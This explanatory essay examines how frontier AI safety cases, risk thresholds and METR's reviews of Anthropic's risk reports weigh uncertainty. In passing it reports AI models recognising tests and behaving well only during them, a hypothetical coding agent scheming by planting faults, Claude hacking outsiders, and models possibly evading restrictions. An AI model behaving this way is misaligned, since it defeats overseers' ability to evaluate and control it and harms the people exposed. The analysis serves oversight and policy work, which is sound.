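Some AI safety researchers count billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths as a catastrophe, which gives a finite loss to start from. Suppose a test costs £10 million and would reveal half of all dangerous flaws, and the disproportion factor is 10. At £2.5 million for each death prevented, the company may refuse the test only if the chance of a flaw is below these figures:

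| Deaths if the flaw stays | Value of the loss | Company may refuse the test if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £2.5 billion | 1 in 1,250 |
| 1 million | £2.5 trillion | 1 in 1.25 million |
| 8 billion | £20,000 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |
| No limit | Infinite | Never |

In the first row, the weighing works much as it did for the pump. Engineers might disagree about whether p is above 1 in 1,250, but the question makes sense and evidence could help answer it. In the third row, the company would have to show that the chance of a flaw was below 1 in 10 billion, and nobody can justify that figure for a system they only partly understand. A finite loss of that size therefore has nearly the same effect as an infinite one.

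The £2.5 million value is also based on small reductions in people's own risk. It was never meant to cover the death of everyone alive, and it leaves out future generations.

Immature evidence is a problem even when the loss is modest, because d, the chance that a test would reveal a flaw, is as uncertain as p, the chance that there is one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

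Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that would kill 1,000 people. If the £10 million test would reveal such a flaw half the time, its expected benefit is £12.5 million and the company must run it. If the test would reveal the flaw only one time in a hundred, the expected benefit is £250,000. The cost is 40 times that, so the company may refuse. Refusing a single poor test is right, since running it would waste money. But a developer with only poor tests could refuse them all and still satisfy the cost rule, while knowing almost nothing about whether its model was safe.

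Cotra proposes producing better evidence before asking anyone to verify safety claims. Investigators would form hypotheses about a model and look for ways to test them. In the formula's terms, this is spending to raise d. ACARP does not obviously account for such research, because Menon and colleagues weigh the cost of closing a particular deficit in one system, while a better testing method would also help with every later model.

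### How much confidence a limit would require

Instead of putting a price on a catastrophe, a regulator could declare some doubts intolerable. Suppose it decided that the yearly chance of a model causing a catastrophe must not exceed one in a million, and the developer has a strong safety case but can say only that the chance is no higher than 1 in 100 if the case is wrong. Multiplying 1 in 100 by the probability that the case is wrong, as for the chemical plant, shows that the developer would need at least 99.99% confidence in the case to meet the limit.

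Research on cyberattacks suggests how far away that is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines an "inability" argument, which claims that a model cannot do the harm in question. The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on the claims that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. If the doubts in the argument's seven components are added together, 95% confidence overall requires 99.3% in each, which the paper already expects to be very hard to achieve. By the same calculation, 99.99% overall would require about 99.9986% in each.

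They warn that the result depends on how the argument is structured, and that separate lines of evidence for the same claim could make the necessary confidence easier to reach. They leave open whether any realistic method could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms. Aircraft and car makers can follow a standard that defines how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself.

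A developer can make its claim easier to support by weakening it. "The system poses no cyber risk" is hard to believe, but a developer might be quite confident that the chance of damage above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. Although weakening the claim doesn't make anyone safer, it lets a decision-maker see the remaining risk in the claim itself, instead of leaving that risk as doubt about a claim that sounds absolute.

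Doubts remain in either case, and the paper recommends telling decision-makers the main ones as well as how confident they should be overall. Because developers have blind spots about their own systems, it also recommends that outsiders look for flaws in the safety case. To estimate probabilities, the contributors tried a version of the Delphi method that uses language models instead of the usual panel of experts. Other people can repeat this process more easily than they can reconvene a human panel. But the process can produce wrong estimates each time it is repeated, and models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

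Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the same cyber argument for attaching evidence directly to the claim about new kinds of attack without explaining why the evidence supports it. Events have also weakened arguments from inability. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic that includes incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders. A developer whose model can plainly carry out attacks has to argue that safeguards will prevent them or that the model can be trusted, and both are harder to test than a lack of ability.

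A developer that cannot reach 99.99% confidence could instead limit the harm that would follow if its safety case were wrong. In the regulator's example, 99% confidence would be enough if restrictions on use lowered the chance of catastrophe, if the safety case was wrong, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The restrictions would need their own evidence, and they would have to work even if the model was trying to evade them.

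If the developer can do neither, a band of intolerable deficits requires it to stop. In the same list of criticisms, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin charges that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Companies sometimes slow down without such a commitment. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training in 2026 after incidents of misalignment, in which models acted against their developers' intentions. But an intolerable band is meant to require stopping regardless of what the company thinks at the time.

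### What the decision-maker understands

People signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that something similar will happen with AI, because companies are in a hurry and can now use AI to generate safety documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them.

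One proposal is for the decision-maker to write a short "personal understanding statement" covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. The decision-maker must be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict what would change it, challenge it and revise it. Where they rely on someone else's understanding, they must say so and justify that trust.

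The statement includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they grasp the matter and whether their decision depends on it. For example, an executive may not know how a certain test works but need only its result. If the decision depends on something the executive does not understand, they must learn it, find a good reason to rely on someone who understands it, or not decide.

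The register resembles ACARP in letting some gaps remain with a written reason. Under ACARP, a company may leave a gap that matters if closing it would cost too much, whereas the register allows a gap to stay open only if it does not affect the decision or if the decision-maker has good grounds to rely on someone else. The register's rule is closer to the value of information, which is zero when no finding would change what anyone does.

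Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two cases. In one, a fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The danger is scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims, for example by planting faults in the code. The company's plan to shut the agent down if something goes wrong raises three timing questions: how long the company takes to respond after detecting a fault, whether the agent becomes more capable while the safety claim is supposed to hold, and what to do about code already in robots that have been sold.

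The other case is the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. The loss would be as large as it could be, and nobody can test the system because it does not yet exist.

ACARP suits RobotCorp fairly well. The possible injuries are serious but limited, and the company can estimate the cost of several remedies, such as paying engineers to review the code or keeping the agent away from safety functions. It could also ask the agent's developer for a safety case covering the agent itself, though Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers do not currently make these available to customers. The book's argument, by contrast, has no test whose cost could be estimated. Evidence about existing systems is relevant to the argument only through theory, so people who disagree about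 the theory will also disagree about how much the evidence matters.

The trials suggest that the method can improve a decision while people are still making it. Barrett and colleagues found that asking whether the understanding was good enough led them to change both the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet used them on anyone, so it is not yet known whether an executive could pass them without understanding the case. They suggest that it may be useful to learn that people cannot understand a very advanced AI. Under their rules, this would be a reason not to proceed if the decision depended on understanding it.

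### A low risk and a weak safety case

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, much as a safety case does, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Reviews of these reports show that someone can accept a risk estimate but reject the argument for it.

In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, which had a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

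METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It came to agree because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The public therefore bore the risk while this evidence accumulated.

Anthropic's next report, in August, covered models up to mid-July and raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. The report also lists four limitations, which are assurance deficits in York's terms. Models may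 have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some kinds of misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

In October, METR gave its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

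That last doubt explains why the two opinions are consistent. A reader can agree with a report and still learn little from it. As an invented example, suppose a reader is 90% sure that the risk is low before opening the report, because the models are not yet capable enough to do much harm. Suppose also that Anthropic's methods would reach the answer "low" 95% of the time if the risk was low and 70% of the time if it was higher. Reading the report should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 92%. If the methods would answer "low" only 5% of the time when the risk was higher, the same conclusion would raise the reader's confidence to over 99%.

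ACARP requires more than an estimate of low risk, which might seem sufficient under ALARP alone. For each of the four limitations, Anthropic would have to obtain more evidence, show that the effect on its estimate was acceptable, or explain why further evidence would take too many resources to obtain. The explanation would also soon be out of date. If the risk is low because a model is not very capable, the argument may not hold for the next model.

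A rating can also stay the same while the case for it weakens. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

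According to ai.rud.is, the August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that help prevent misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so no list of known deficits could have included it. Because of the gap, Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### Who accepts the doubt now

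Anthropic and other AI companies assess the risk from their own models and decide whether to train and release them. They stand to gain from going ahead, while nearly everyone else would share the harm from a catastrophe. The pump's maker has the same conflict of interest, but far more people are exposed to the risk from AI.

Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model may spot gaps in an argument, but its review is hardly independent evidence of whether it can be trusted.

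Outside evaluators have gained much better access during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the October review of misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

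The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was giving a METR team access like that of an employee. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six METR staff can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

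Redaction can make a report's conclusions hard for readers to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a real danger. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

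Cotra argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view, without trusting its judgement on hard questions. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators were competent and make it harder for companies to choose friendly ones. Under ACARP, outsiders could use the published evidence to challenge a company's reasons for leaving a particular doubt open. Cotra accepts that openness will never be complete. For example, METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts.

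Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own procedures for approving a model. The company's safety claims would be harder to check because, in Cotra's view, companies currently make claims that are too general and imprecise to verify. To judge whether the company should have accepted the remaining doubt, the auditor would also need a standard for how much doubt is acceptable.
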